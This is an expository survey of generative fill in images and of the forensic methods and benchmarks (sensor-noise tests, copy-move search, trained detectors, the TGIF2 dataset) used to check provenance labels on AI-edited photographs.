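# Detecting generative fill in photographs and film, and whether provenance labels on AI-edited images can be verified

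## Inpainting, provenance labels and what it means to verify one

Inpainting means filling a missing or selected area of an image so that it matches its surroundings. When a generative AI model makes the new content, it is called generative fill, after the command in Adobe Photoshop. A photographer can use it to remove a stranger from a beach picture, a film editor to remove a microphone from a shot, and a forger to put a weapon on a table. Because the result often looks like an ordinary photograph, a growing number of tools attach a provenance label, a statement about how someone made or edited the image. How far anyone can check the label depends on what the fill did to the pixels and which part of the label is in doubt.

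### From retouching to generative fill

The word "inpainting" comes from the conservation of paintings. Where paint has flaked off a panel, a conservator may retouch the gap, but restorers in earlier centuries often painted over sound original paint as well. In the early nineteenth century the restorer Pietro Edwards recommended retouching only the areas of loss. A conference in Rome in 1930 made it a principle of the new profession to use inpainting, which stays inside the loss, instead of overpainting, which extends beyond it. According to Paintings Conservation Wiki's *Inpainting*, the same conference asked for easily removable materials and thorough documentation of the treatment.

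*Image inpainting* (Bertalmio, Sapiro and colleagues, 2000) brought the term from art restoration into computing. The user marks the region to restore, and the program imitates a restorer's technique by carrying lines and colours inward from the edge of the hole. (This boundary-diffusion inpainting is unrelated to the diffusion models described below.) The paper defines inpainting as "the technique of modifying an image in an undetectable form". This definition keeps the conservator's aim of making the fill hard to see, but drops the requirement to record where it is.

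Spreading colour inward from the edges of a hole works for scratches but blurs anything larger. Patch copying solved this by searching the rest of the picture for small squares that resemble the edge of the hole and copying them in with their texture. Both methods can only rearrange what the photograph already contains. Neural networks trained on large collections of images removed that limit, since they can generate a plausible stretch of wall or grass that appears nowhere else in the frame.

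Text-guided fill grew out of diffusion models, which make a picture by starting from noise and gradually removing it. Training such a model directly on pixels often took hundreds of days of graphics-processor time. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) instead ran the process on the compressed code of an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it. They also added layers that let a text prompt guide the result, and their models set a new best score for inpainting.

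### How a generative fill works

A fill begins with a mask, a black-and-white map of the photograph. Hugging Face's *Inpainting*, a guide to the company's open-source image library Diffusers, sets out the usual convention: the model fills the white pixels and keeps the black ones. The user also types a prompt, for instance "skis". (Film needs a mask for every frame, and the fills have to agree from one frame to the next.)

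*DinoLizer* (Doi, Itier and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages of inpainting in most current models. First, an encoder shrinks the photograph to a grid of numbers, called the code. In Stable Diffusion, a widely used family of open models, the grid has one cell for every 8 by 8 pixels, so a photograph of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128. This compression preserves outlines, colours and the general look of a surface, but loses most of the random noise from the camera sensor.

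In the second stage, the model fills the masked part of the grid with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by the prompt and the surrounding cells. For *TGIF2*, a large collection of AI-filled photographs for testing forensic tools, Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) used between 10 and 50 steps for most fills and made three versions of each from different random starting points. Each start gives different skis, and no version is the correct one, because the model has no access to what was behind the mask.

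In the third stage a decoder turns the grid back into pixels. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, write the whole process as

$$\tilde{x} = \mathcal{D}(\text{ReverseDiffusion}(\mathcal{E}(x), M))$$

where $x$ is the original photograph, $M$ the mask, $\mathcal{E}$ the encoder, $\mathcal{D}$ the decoder and $\tilde{x}$ the finished picture. The decoder is the outermost operation, and it runs over the entire grid. So even if the model left every cell outside the mask exactly as it was, the decoder would still redraw every pixel outside the mask, without the fine detail that the encoder threw away. Nebioglu and colleagues show a face in which the user masked only the nose and Stable Diffusion 1.4 visibly distorted the area around an eye.

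Some models add a second source of change outside the mask. Developers train special inpainting versions to blend the fill smoothly at the mask's edge, and Hugging Face warns that these versions are more likely to alter the area the user wanted to keep. Ordinary versions tend to preserve that area better but leave a visible outline around the fill.

### Spliced and fully regenerated outputs

At this point the software holds two pictures, the original $x$ and the redrawn $\tilde{x}$, and it can save either of two things. It can save $\tilde{x}$ as it stands. This is a fully regenerated output: the model has redrawn every pixel, though only the masked area looks different. Or it can cut the filled area out of $\tilde{x}$ and paste it into the original:

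$$y = M\tilde{x} + (1-M)\,x$$

In a spliced output, the new picture $y$ takes the generated pixel wherever the mask is 1 and the original pixel wherever it is 0.

Mareen and colleagues masked part of a photograph, gave Stable Diffusion XL the prompt "skis", and saved both the fully regenerated picture and a splice of the new area into the original. The two look much alike at normal size, but enlarging the regenerated picture reveals small changes in the teeth, sunglasses and beard, all well away from the skis. The splice matches the original pixel for pixel in those places.

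A spliced area may not match its surroundings. Mareen and colleagues left spliced versions from Stable Diffusion XL out of the full dataset because that model shifts the colours of the whole picture, which makes the splice visible. Regeneration can also change a picture's dimensions. Their version of Stable Diffusion 2 returned pictures of 512 by 512 pixels whatever the size of the input.

Which output a user gets depends on the tool, and often on one setting inside it.

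| Tool and setting | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| Photoshop, Generative Fill | Spliced, with a soft gradient at the border |
| Automatic1111 (an interface for Stable Diffusion), "Only masked" | Spliced |
| Diffusers, default setting | Fully regenerated |
| Diffusers, with `padding_mask_crop` | Spliced |
| OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.6 | No promise that pixels outside the edit stay the same |

The first four rows are based on tests in which Nebioglu and colleagues ran each tool unmodified. Mareen and colleagues agree on Photoshop but count Diffusers among the tools that splice. The settings explain the difference, since Hugging Face documents `padding_mask_crop` and a separate overlay function as options that the user must turn on.

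The last row needs more care because OpenAI has not described its image models in the terms used here. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.6 prompting guide* advises anyone who needs part of an image to remain pixel-identical to composite the edit into the original, which amounts to splicing by hand. The *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* gives the same advice for the previous version and warns that repeated edits can change details the user meant to preserve. According to OpenAI's *Image generation*, the model uses the mask as guidance and may not follow its exact shape. An older model, gpt-image-1, replaced the entire image even when given a mask, which OpenAI's support staff confirmed as a known limitation in a thread on the company's developer forum, *Image editing / inpainting with a mask for gpt-image-1 replaces the entire image*.

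A label that names only the software doesn't show how many pixels changed. Two people can make the same fill with the same model, and one of them can then paste only the filled area back into the original with any image editor.

### Labels and the four questions

Provenance labels come in three kinds. Signed metadata is a record that accompanies the file and carries a cryptographic signature, which lets software detect later changes to the record. The best-known form is Content Credentials, which list an image's origin and edits and follow the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A watermark is a pattern that a tool hides in the pixels and a matching program can detect. A visible notice is a caption, icon or line of text on or next to the picture.

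Suppose a news agency receives a photograph of a desk, with a label marking generative fill in the lower left corner. Verifying that label could mean any of four things.

Someone checking a provenance label may want to know whether its record is authentic. A signature is the right evidence for this, because it can establish that the holder of a certain key signed the record and that the record still belongs to this file. It doesn't establish that the signer told the truth, since a signature on a false statement passes the same check.

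Whether anyone filled part of the picture is a separate question. A checker who trusts the signer can rely on the provenance record for the answer. Otherwise, she needs evidence from outside the record, ideally the original photograph, which she could lay over the labelled one. Usually she has no original and must look for forensic traces, which are measurable irregularities that the edit left in the pixels.

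The extent of a fill, or where it is, depends on how the tool saved its output. In a splice, the pixels that changed are the same ones that show something new, except for a soft border. In a fully regenerated output, every pixel is new, so "lower left corner" would be right about the content but wrong about the pixels. Doi and colleagues met this ambiguity when training a program to find fills. The usual training data has two classes, real and filled, and labels redrawn background "real" although it carries traces of the autoencoder. They gave redrawn background its own class, and the program's results improved.

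If a photograph has no label, there is no signature to check, so showing that nobody filled it takes other evidence. Either of two kinds would be enough. One is knowledge that every tool that could have touched the picture attaches a label, and that the label could not have been lost along the way. The other is a pixel test that rarely misses a fill. A test can be good enough to support an existing label and still be useless for this purpose, and the standard measures show the difference.

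### Measuring detection and localization

Forensic researchers distinguish detection from localization. Detection classifies a whole image as altered or unaltered, while localization marks the altered pixels and so shows how much of the image was changed.

The usual score for localization is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a predicted mask matches the true one. Take a small picture of 10,000 pixels in which the true mask covers 100. A program marks 80 pixels as filled, and 60 of those lie inside the true mask. Its precision, the share of marked pixels that are right, is 60/80, or 0.75. Its recall, the share of the true mask that it found, is 60/100, or 0.60. F1 combines the two:

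$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67$$

A program that marks all 10,000 pixels scores poorly, because recall rises to 1 but precision falls to 0.01, giving an F1 of about 0.02. Programs of this kind give each pixel a probability, so somebody also has to choose a cut-off. Mareen and colleagues use 0.5, as do Doi and colleagues.

F1 has two limitations that matter for labels. First, Mareen and colleagues average it over manipulated images only. This is sensible for a localization score, but it means that a high F1 does not show how many pixels the same program would mark in an untouched photograph. Second, for fully regenerated images, the true mask is by convention the area the user selected. In the example above, a program that correctly marked every redrawn pixel would mark the whole picture and get an F1 of 0.02.

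The common measure for detection is AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a detector scores a random altered image above a random real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a detector gives three altered images the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two real ones 0.5 and 0.2, the altered image scores higher in five of the six possible altered-real pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, about 0.83. Mareen and colleagues prefer AUC to F1 because some detectors label almost everything fake, which inflates F1.

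But AUC measures only how well a detector ranks images, and a verdict also requires a cut-off. Nebioglu and colleagues found that one detector built on the image-and-text model CLIP reached an AUC of 0.845 on fully regenerated fills, but caught only 12% of them at the cut-off used in the tests.

The false positive rate is the share of untouched photographs that a detector wrongly flags. Even a small rate can make many of a detector's alarms false when fills are rare. Nebioglu and colleagues ran another published detector, which they call Corvi2023, and it flagged 1% of real photographs and 89% of fully regenerated ones. At those rates, if ten of 1,000 photographs contained a regenerated fill, it would flag about nine of the ten and about ten of the 990 untouched ones, so more than half of its alarms would be false.

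The same detector flagged only 11% of spliced fills. Among 100 untouched photographs and 100 spliced ones, it would flag about twelve, of which eleven are spliced, so in this mixture a flag is good evidence of a fill. It would pass 99 of the untouched photographs and 89 of the spliced ones. Passing is almost no evidence that a photograph contains no fill, since it lowers the chance of one only from 50% to 47%.

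## Theory and early experiments: copied patches and missing sensor noise

Before diffusion models, forensic researchers usually knew what a fill would have done to the pixels, because the programs that made fills followed published rules. Programs that copied patches left parts of the picture that matched too well, and programs that spread colour inward left areas that were too smooth. Both also replaced pixels that carried a faint pattern from the camera's sensor, so the pattern was missing from the fill. Researchers built tests for all of these traces between 2004 and 2021, but most of these tests are of little use on current generative fills. The sensor test is a partial exception, and it is the only one that can give good evidence that an area is untouched.

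### How copying fills a hole

Boundary-diffusion inpainting blurs large holes, so it was unsuitable for removing a person from a photograph. *Region Filling and Object Removal by Exemplar-Based Image Inpainting* (Criminisi, Pérez and Toyama, 2004) describes a program that fills the hole by copying pixels from elsewhere in the picture. It repeatedly picks a small square on the edge of the hole, 9 by 9 pixels by default, finds the most similar square elsewhere, and copies the missing pixels across. One of the paper's examples removes a person who covered about 19% of the picture.

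The order turns out to matter a great deal. If the program worked inward in rings, like someone peeling an onion, a straight horizon crossing the hole could come out curved. So it gives each square on the rim a priority,

$$P(p) = C(p)\,D(p)$$

where $p$ is the pixel at the centre of the square. $C(p)$, the confidence term, is the average confidence of the pixels in the square, which starts at 1 for original pixels and 0 for empty ones. $D(p)$, the data term, is large where a strong edge in the picture runs straight into the hole.

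A square centred on a corner pixel of a rectangular hole has 56 original pixels out of 81, so $C$ is 0.69. A square centred on an edge pixel halfway along a side has only 36, so $C$ is 0.44. If the data terms are equal, the program starts at the corner. But a roofline that meets the side at a right angle can raise the data term there enough that the program extends the roofline first.

The program compares the known part of the chosen square with the same part of every fully original square in the search area. It picks the square with the smallest sum of squared colour differences and uses it to fill in only the missing pixels. Each new pixel gets the confidence of the chosen square (0.69 at the corner), so confidence falls towards the middle of the hole.

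Criminisi and colleagues left the copied pixel values unchanged because they reasoned that adding noise or smoothing would more likely make the fill look less like its surroundings. The fill therefore consists of exact copies of pixels that an investigator can still see elsewhere in the same picture.

The search was slow because its running time grows with the number of squares in the hole times the number outside it. *PatchMatch* (Barnes, Shechtman and colleagues, 2009) made it fast enough for interactive editing. The algorithm first gives every square a random partner. Nearly all these matches are bad, but if there are as many possible partners as squares, the chance that at least one is exactly right is about 63%. Each square then tries its neighbours' partners, shifted by one pixel, so a single good match spreads across a region. Finally, the algorithm tries random positions around each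 square's best partner so far, halving the search radius each time, which helps it escape from poor matches. Four or five rounds are usually enough. On a 0.35-megapixel picture, it took 2.65 seconds, compared with 87.7 seconds for a standard search tree with the same average error.

Hole filling with PatchMatch starts from a rough fill and refines the whole hole together, rather than finishing one square at a time. The program finds a matching square for each of the overlapping 7 by 7 squares in the hole, then sets each pixel to the average of the colours that the matches give for it. It repeats these steps, working up from a small version of the picture to full size.

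A pixel well inside the hole belongs to 49 overlapping squares. If all 49 have partners at the same distance and in the same direction, they all give the same source pixel, and their average is an exact copy of it. Where two copied stretches meet, the 49 values differ and their average is slightly blurred. Barnes and colleagues remark that the output of such methods typically contains large contiguous chunks of the input, so a PatchMatch fill is mostly duplicates, with near-duplicates along the seams.

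### Searching for the copies

*Exposing Digital Forgeries by Detecting Duplicated Image Regions* (Popescu and Farid, 2004) covers a simpler forgery, in which someone copies a piece of background and pastes it over a person. Comparing every possible pair of regions would take far too long, so the method sorts small blocks of the image instead.

Their program takes every overlapping 8 by 8 pixel block in the picture, which gives 255,025 blocks for a 512 by 512 image. Principal component analysis, a standard way to describe data with fewer numbers, typically cuts each block from 64 values to 32. The program then rounds the values to remove slight differences caused by noise or compression. Next it sorts the blocks in dictionary order, which puts blocks with similar contents close together in the list. For each pair of near neighbours in the list, it records the offset, which is the distance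 and direction between the two blocks in the picture.

All the blocks in a copied region share one offset. The program keeps only offsets that occur at least 128 times, and it ignores any shorter than 16 pixels because adjacent blocks of plain sky always look alike. A copied square with sides of $s$ pixels contains $(s-7)^2$ of these blocks, so under these settings the program can detect only squares at least 19 pixels wide.

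To test the program, Popescu and Farid copied a random square to another place in each of 100 photographs, using squares from 32 to 160 pixels wide, and then compressed the images or added noise. The program found nearly all the copies, with few false positives, except when the squares were small and the compression or noise was heavy.

An exemplar-based fill is harder to find this way. A 9 by 9 square contains only four 8 by 8 blocks, and the square next to it may come from the other side of the picture, so no single offset has to occur 128 times. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2008) scored each block by itself in *Detection of digital doctoring in exemplar-based inpainted images*. Subtracting one block from another leaves a zero wherever their pixels are identical. The zeros are scattered if the blocks match by chance, but form a large connected patch if pixels were copied. In the example above,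 a square halfway along the side of the hole takes 45 adjacent pixels from its source, which would give a connected patch of 45 zeros.

Wu and colleagues turned this matching score into a number between 0 and 1 and treated blocks above a cut-off as tampered. Their method scores the blocks in an area already under suspicion, so a person or another tool has to pick the area first.

Finding a pair of duplicates also doesn't show which of the two is the copy, and a detector that marks both would label some untouched background as fill. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2015), in *An efficient forgery detection algorithm for object removal by exemplar-based image inpainting*, added a step called fragment splicing detection to tell them apart. The fragments of a fill lie edge to edge, while their sources are scattered across the picture, so the side of the match that forms a compact patchwork is probably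 the fill. They also sped up the search by comparing only blocks that a quick check of their pixel values had already paired.

### Why repetitive scenes cause false alarms

In an uncompressed photograph, random noise makes even two patches of the same blank wall differ. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2 grey levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255, two pixels of the wall have about a 1 in 7 chance of having exactly the same value, and two blocks of 64 pixels have less than a 1 in $10^{54}$ chance of matching at every pixel. An exact match would be near-proof of copying.

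JPEG compression makes copied patches harder to detect. It works on blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, and at low quality it may store a plain block as little more than its average colour, so thousands of untouched blocks of sky become identical. Overexposed areas, where every pixel is at the maximum value, are identical even without compression. Compression also alters the copies slightly, so a detector has to accept approximate matches, which occur naturally in brickwork, grass or rows of windows.

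Requiring a common offset helps against scattered coincidences but not against a regular building, whose evenly spaced windows also produce a common offset. *Revisiting copy-move forgery detection by considering realistic image with SGO* addresses this problem; SGO stands for "similar but genuine objects". The problem has no clean solution for fills, because copying works best in repetitive scenes such as lawns, where a detector also finds the most matches between genuine patches.

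One shortcut is to compare only distinctive points, such as corners. D'Amiano, Cozzolino and colleagues (2017), in *A PatchMatch-based Dense-field Algorithm for Video Copy-Move Detection and Localization*, point out that this fails completely when someone hides an object under smooth background, because the copy then contains no distinctive points. They compared features around every pixel instead, using a version of PatchMatch itself for the search. Film produces many more false matches than a photograph, because a minute holds about 1,500 frames and neighbouring frames are nearly the same. D'Amiano and colleagues kept a suspected copy only if the area it matched had also been flagged as a suspected copy.

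Even a perfect duplicate search can find only fills made by copying. Boundary-diffusion and generative fills contain no copied blocks, so a search that finds no duplicates does not rule out either kind in an unlabeled image.

### The sensor noise fingerprint

Another approach is to look for something the camera put into the picture and check whether it is still there. No two pixels on a sensor respond to light in quite the same way, and the pattern of differences stays fixed for the life of the camera, or close to it. Chen, Fridrich and colleagues (2007), in *Imaging Sensor Noise as Digital X-Ray for Revealing Forgeries*, used the pattern to find altered regions. In simplified form their model of a photograph is

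$$I = I_0 + I_0 K + \Theta$$

where $I_0$ is the scene as a perfect sensor would record it, $K$ is the fingerprint, with one value for each pixel, and $\Theta$ is all the other noise. The fingerprint multiplies the scene, so it is stronger in bright areas and nearly absent in dark ones. It also vanishes where the picture is overexposed.

The signal is too weak to detect in a single pixel, so the test has to pool thousands. Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, measured his own iPhone and found values of $K$ mostly between −0.01 and 0.01. In a chapter on the same technique, Fridrich puts the average energy of the pattern in a mid-grey area at 0.5, or a typical change of 0.7 grey levels per pixel.

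Before running the test, an investigator has to estimate $K$ from other photographs by the same camera. For each photograph $I_k$ a denoising filter $F$ makes a smoothed version, and subtracting it leaves a residual $W_k = I_k - F(I_k)$. This contains the fingerprint together with a lot of other noise. Up to a constant factor, the estimate is

$$\hat{K} = \frac{\sum_k W_k I_k}{\sum_k I_k^2}$$

The other noise changes from shot to shot and averages out, while the fingerprint remains. Chen and colleagues used 30 pictures of blue sky or of an evenly lit surface, and estimated that about 50 ordinary photographs would work as well. Farid says a reliable estimate takes 10 to 20 pictures. Both methods require the camera itself or a supply of its unedited pictures, and often neither is available for an anonymous image on the internet.

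The test then calculates the correlation between the residual $W$ of a block in the questioned photograph and the expected pattern $I\hat{K}$. The correlation is small but positive in an untouched block and should be about zero in a filled one, whatever method made the fill. This holds even for pixels copied from elsewhere in the same photograph, because they carry the fingerprint of the place they came from. Changes to contrast, sharpness or colour leave the fingerprint in place, so the test does not detect them.

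### How large a fill has to be

How much such a test can establish depends on the size of the block. Suppose, for example, that untouched blocks in a photograph have an average correlation of 0.05, and that the investigator will tolerate mistaking a filled block for an untouched one 1 time in 1,000.

In a block of $N$ pixels with no fingerprint, the measured correlation still varies by chance around zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{N}$. A normal distribution exceeds 3.09 standard deviations 1 time in 1,000, so the cut-off has to be $3.09/\sqrt{N}$. Untouched blocks vary by about the same amount around 0.05. The share of them that falls below the cut-off, and so fails the test, is

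$$\Phi\left(3.09 - 0.05\sqrt{N}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below $z$ standard deviations.

| Block | Cut-off for the correlation | Untouched blocks that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 pixels | 0.024 | about 0.05% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | 0.048 | about 46% |
| 32 × 32 pixels | 0.097 | about 93% |

The test works very well on the largest block, but it rejects nearly every block of the smallest size, untouched or filled, because the cut-off there is almost twice the correlation that an untouched block normally has. Lowering the cut-off doesn't help. If it were low enough that only 0.05% of untouched 32 by 32 blocks failed, about 96% of filled ones would pass.

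Using a larger block doesn't help detect a small fill either. A 32 by 32 fill inside a 128 by 128 block replaces one sixteenth of the pixels, which lowers the expected correlation from 0.05 to about 0.047. Such a block would fail about 0.2% of the time, hardly more often than an untouched one. This method therefore can't determine whether an image contains a fill of this size, which is enough to remove a distant face or change a digit on a sign.

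Processing makes detection harder. If compression halved the average correlation to 0.025, a 128 by 128 block would do only as well as a 64 by 64 block did before, and the investigator would need blocks 256 pixels wide to make up the loss. Even at the original correlation of 0.05, about one in nine untouched photographs of four million pixels would have at least one block that fails, because each photograph contains 244 separate 128 by 128 blocks.

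A pass, however, is strong evidence that a block has not been filled. If a 128 by 128 block is equally likely to be filled or untouched before the test, passing lowers the chance that it is filled from 50% to about 0.1%. With Corvi2023, the detector in the previous section, a pass lowered that chance only to 47% on spliced fills. A pass from Corvi2023 means that it found nothing suspicious, whereas a pass here means that the camera's own pattern is still in place. However, the test could still miss a small fill within the block, and someone with enough photographs from the same camera could estimate its fingerprint and add it to a fill.

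### The sensor test on real photographs

In a real photograph, the expected correlation varies with each block's brightness and texture and with how much compression has flattened it, rather than staying at 0.05. Chen and colleagues built a formula that predicts the correlation for each block from these properties, and fitted it to more than 30,000 blocks from 20 ordinary photographs. They chose blocks of 128 by 128 pixels as a compromise, since larger blocks would blur the outline of the altered region.

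They set the cut-off so that a block without the fingerprint would pass about 3% of the time. They marked a block below the cut-off as tampered only if the formula gave a similar untouched block less than a 1% chance of falling below it. This protects dark or heavily textured areas from false alarms, but it also leaves them unmarked without any useful test, so an unmarked area in the final map has not always been verified. The program then drops any marked region smaller than 64 by 64 pixels and slightly enlarges the rest, because the block test can miss the edges of an altered area.

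Chen and colleagues made two forgeries from each of three cameras and saved each one uncompressed and at JPEG qualities of 90 and 75. To look for false alarms, they ran the program on more than 400 untouched photographs from the same cameras at JPEG quality 90. Every false alarm occurred where overexposed background met dark detail, such as white sky seen through black branches. No fingerprint survives in such areas, so the test can't authenticate them. A longer version of the work, *Determining image origin and integrity using sensor noise* (Chen, Fridrich and colleagues, 2008), extends the tests to resizing, gamma correction and denoising.

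A later paper, *Guided Filtering for PRNU-Based Localization*, replaces the fixed square window with weights that adapt to the content of the picture, and reports much better detection of small forgeries. PRNU, or photo-response non-uniformity, is the technical name of the fingerprint. A window that follows the outline of an object helps because it leaves out the untouched pixels around it, but the number of pixels in a small fill still limits the test.

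### Fills that are too smooth

Boundary-diffusion inpainting leaves neither duplicates nor texture. Its trace shows up in the Laplacian, a measure of how far a pixel differs from its surroundings. On a pixel grid it is the sum of the four neighbouring values minus four times the pixel's own value. As the *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) explain, the simplest diffusion fill solves the equation

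$$-\Delta u = 0$$

inside the hole, where $\Delta u$ is the Laplacian of the filled picture $u$, and the known pixels fix the values at the edge. Each filled pixel is then the average of its four neighbours, and the Laplacian is zero all through the fill.

Noise keeps an untouched photograph from looking like this. If each pixel has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels, the Laplacian has a standard deviation of about 9 ($2\sqrt{20}$). Inside the fill, the Laplacian would be exactly zero if pixel values weren't rounded to whole numbers, and the rounding gives it a standard deviation of only about 1.3.

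Most practical methods are more complex. The Navier–Stokes method of 2001, named after the equations of fluid flow, extends lines of equal brightness into the hole, which keeps the Laplacian nearly constant along each line but does not make it zero. In 2017, Li, Luo and Huang therefore designed a test that measures how much the Laplacian varies along such lines. Very little variation suggests a fill.

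Wu and Zhou (2021), in *GIID-Net*, later tried this Laplacian test on 10,000 filled images, 1,000 from each of ten methods. Its pixel-level AUC, which measures how well it ranks single pixels rather than whole images, was 0.72 on Navier–Stokes fills but only 0.57 on fills by Telea's method, another form of boundary diffusion. The average across all ten methods was 0.50, no better than guessing. Wu and Zhou blame the hand-designed features. Compression may also have contributed, since several of their image sources were JPEG collections and JPEG smooths plain areas that nobody has filled.

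### Networks trained to find fills

By 2019 neural networks were making fills with new structure, which rules of this kind no longer described. That year Li and Huang trained another network to find the traces. Their detector, HP-FCN, starts with a high-pass filter, which replaces each pixel by its difference from a neighbour. This removes most of what the picture shows and keeps the fine noise. Wu and Zhou suggest that it works because inpainting programs are designed to make fills look realistic, with little attention to noise that nobody can see.

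HP-FCN located fills well when it was trained on images from the same inpainting method. Li and Huang did not test it on fills from other methods, which anyone checking a picture of unknown origin would need to detect. Wu and Zhou did run tests on unfamiliar methods, and they built a detector for such fills called IID-Net (GIID-Net in the 2021 preprint). It combines the high-pass filter with an ordinary learned filter and a third that learns to predict each pixel from its neighbours and outputs the prediction error. A search program sampled 1,000 of about $10^{18}$ possible designs for the middle of the network and kept the best. The last part of the network compares each area of the picture with similar areas and with its immediate surroundings.

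The automated search improved the results more than the filters did. With a plain input layer and no search, the average pixel-level AUC was 0.898. The best combination of filters raised it to 0.914, the search to 0.963, and the remaining additions to 0.982.

Wu and Zhou trained IID-Net on 48,000 images filled by one neural method, gated convolution, and then tested it on images filled by all ten methods. They also tested the competing detectors as released, and retrained HP-FCN on their own images.

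| Detector (pixel-level AUC) | Six neural methods | Two boundary-diffusion methods | Two copying methods | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplacian test | 0.45 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| HP-FCN, as released | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| HP-FCN, retrained | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| ManTra-Net, as released | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| IID-Net | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The released HP-FCN did little better than guessing, probably because it had been trained on fills from a single method and only on rectangular masks. Retraining fixed this except on EdgeConnect, a neural method, where it scored 0.75. IID-Net scored at least 0.957 on each of the nine methods it had not seen in training. Networks trained on neural fills generally did better on unseen methods than networks trained on older kinds of fill.

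ManTra-Net detects many kinds of forgery. Its score of 0.98 on boundary-diffusion fills is less impressive than it looks because, as Mareen and colleagues note, some of its training data came from the inpainting function in OpenCV, a free image-processing library. That function offers the same two boundary-diffusion methods.

Wu and Zhou conclude that different inpainting methods leave common traces. That is plausible, but part of the result may have a simpler explanation. They made their training images with the splice formula, pasting the fill into an otherwise untouched original. Whatever method made the fill, each image therefore has camera noise outside the mask and something else inside. A network could learn that contrast, which fully regenerated images lack, without learning anything about inpainting.

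One demonstration is evidence against the simple explanation. Wu and Zhou gave IID-Net a picture that another network had rebuilt entirely from SIFT descriptors, which are numerical summaries of a photograph's distinctive points. IID-Net marked nearly the whole frame as generated, while ManTra-Net, which detects areas that differ from the rest, marked almost nothing. This was only one example, and marking the whole frame would not show where the content had changed.

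IID-Net also coped with a picture that two different neural methods had filled in two places. ManTra-Net found only one of the fills.

IID-Net's score fell almost in a straight line as noise, blur or compression became stronger. Blurring with a 5 by 5 filter lowered the score by around 10%. Wu and Zhou accept that stronger processing would destroy the evidence, but argue that it would also spoil the picture and defeat the forger's purpose. This seems too hopeful, because people are used to small, heavily compressed pictures on messaging apps, and a forger can count on them not to find poor quality suspicious.

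Every test picture contained a fill, so the results don't show how often IID-Net would mark something in an untouched photograph, or whether it would be useful on an unlabelled one. The localization scores in the previous section have the same limitation.

### On current fills

Mareen and colleagues write that specialised inpainting detectors, both Laplacian-based and trained, have largely given way to general detectors for many types of forgery. The oldest tests stopped working because a generative model makes new pixels, so a duplicate search has no source to find, and it produces texture, so the Laplacian test has no unnatural smoothness to measure. The trained networks of 2019 to 2021 learned from fills made by earlier kinds of model.

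The sensor test does not depend on any of this. In principle it works on a spliced generative fill as it did on a pasted patch in 2007, if the investigator can estimate the sensor's fingerprint and the fill is large enough. Photoshop's Generative Fill produces spliced outputs, so the test covers a good deal of ordinary editing. When a tool regenerates the whole image, the autoencoder strips most of the sensor noise from the entire frame. The picture would then fail the test almost everywhere, and the result would not show where the new content is or whether the software had changed anything a viewer could see.

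## Benchmarks of detectors on diffusion-based fill

The sensor test needs the camera or a supply of its pictures. Someone checking an anonymous file usually has neither and has to rely on a detector trained on other people's fills. Researchers test such a detector by masking part of a real photograph, letting a model fill it, and comparing the pixels the detector marks with the mask. Because they know which pixels were filled, they can measure whether the detector notices a fill and how well it outlines one. The scores hold for the models, photographs and file formats in the test. They are only a guess for tools that were not included, and several benchmarks measure how far off that guess is.

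### The TGIF2 dataset

Mareen and colleagues published TGIF2 in March 2026. They started from 3,124 photographs in MS-COCO, a public collection of Flickr pictures in which people have outlined the objects. They made three masks for each photograph: the outline of one object, the rectangle around that object, and a rectangle of random size in a random place. The random rectangles were at least 64 pixels wide and covered at most 60% of the picture's width and height.

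Six models filled the masks. Stable Diffusion 2 and Stable Diffusion XL are open models. Adobe Firefly is a commercial model, which the researchers used through Photoshop in early 2024. The other three are from FLUX.1, a newer open family by Black Forest Labs that uses a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models. Of these three, only FLUX.1 Fill dev was trained specifically for inpainting, but FLUX.1 dev and FLUX.1 schnell (a fast version) made better fills on average.

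For object masks, the researchers used the object's name and a caption of the photograph as the prompt, except in Photoshop, where they used only the name. For random masks, they left the prompt empty. Photoshop rejected the words "knife" and, to the researchers' surprise, "frisbee", so they excluded both kinds of object.

Each model made three versions of each fill, so a set with object masks holds 3,124 × 2 × 3 = 18,744 pictures, and a set with random masks holds 9,372. Most models have both a spliced and a fully regenerated set, but Photoshop has only spliced pictures, and Stable Diffusion XL has only regenerated ones because its colour shift ruled out splicing. The 19 sets contain 271,788 edited pictures in total. About a tenth of the photographs are used for testing, and no kind of object appears in both the training and test sets.

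### Localization on spliced and regenerated fills

Mareen and colleagues first ran eight published localization programs without retraining them. Five averaged an F1 of 0.18 or less even on spliced fills. The other three, CAT-Net, TruFor and MMFusion, did much better. CAT-Net detects disturbances in the traces that JPEG compression leaves. TruFor combines the picture with a noise map from Noiseprint++, a network that learned the processing traces typical of different camera models, so it needs no other photographs from the same camera. MMFusion extends TruFor's design.

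| Average F1 | Spliced, object masks | Spliced, random masks | All spliced | Regenerated, object masks | Regenerated, random masks | All regenerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAT-Net | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

If a program marks 100 pixels for a 100-pixel fill and 89 of them are right, its F1 is 0.89. CAT-Net therefore outlines a spliced fill well enough to check a label that gives the fill's position. On Photoshop's fills, the three programs scored 0.86, 0.79 and 0.72.

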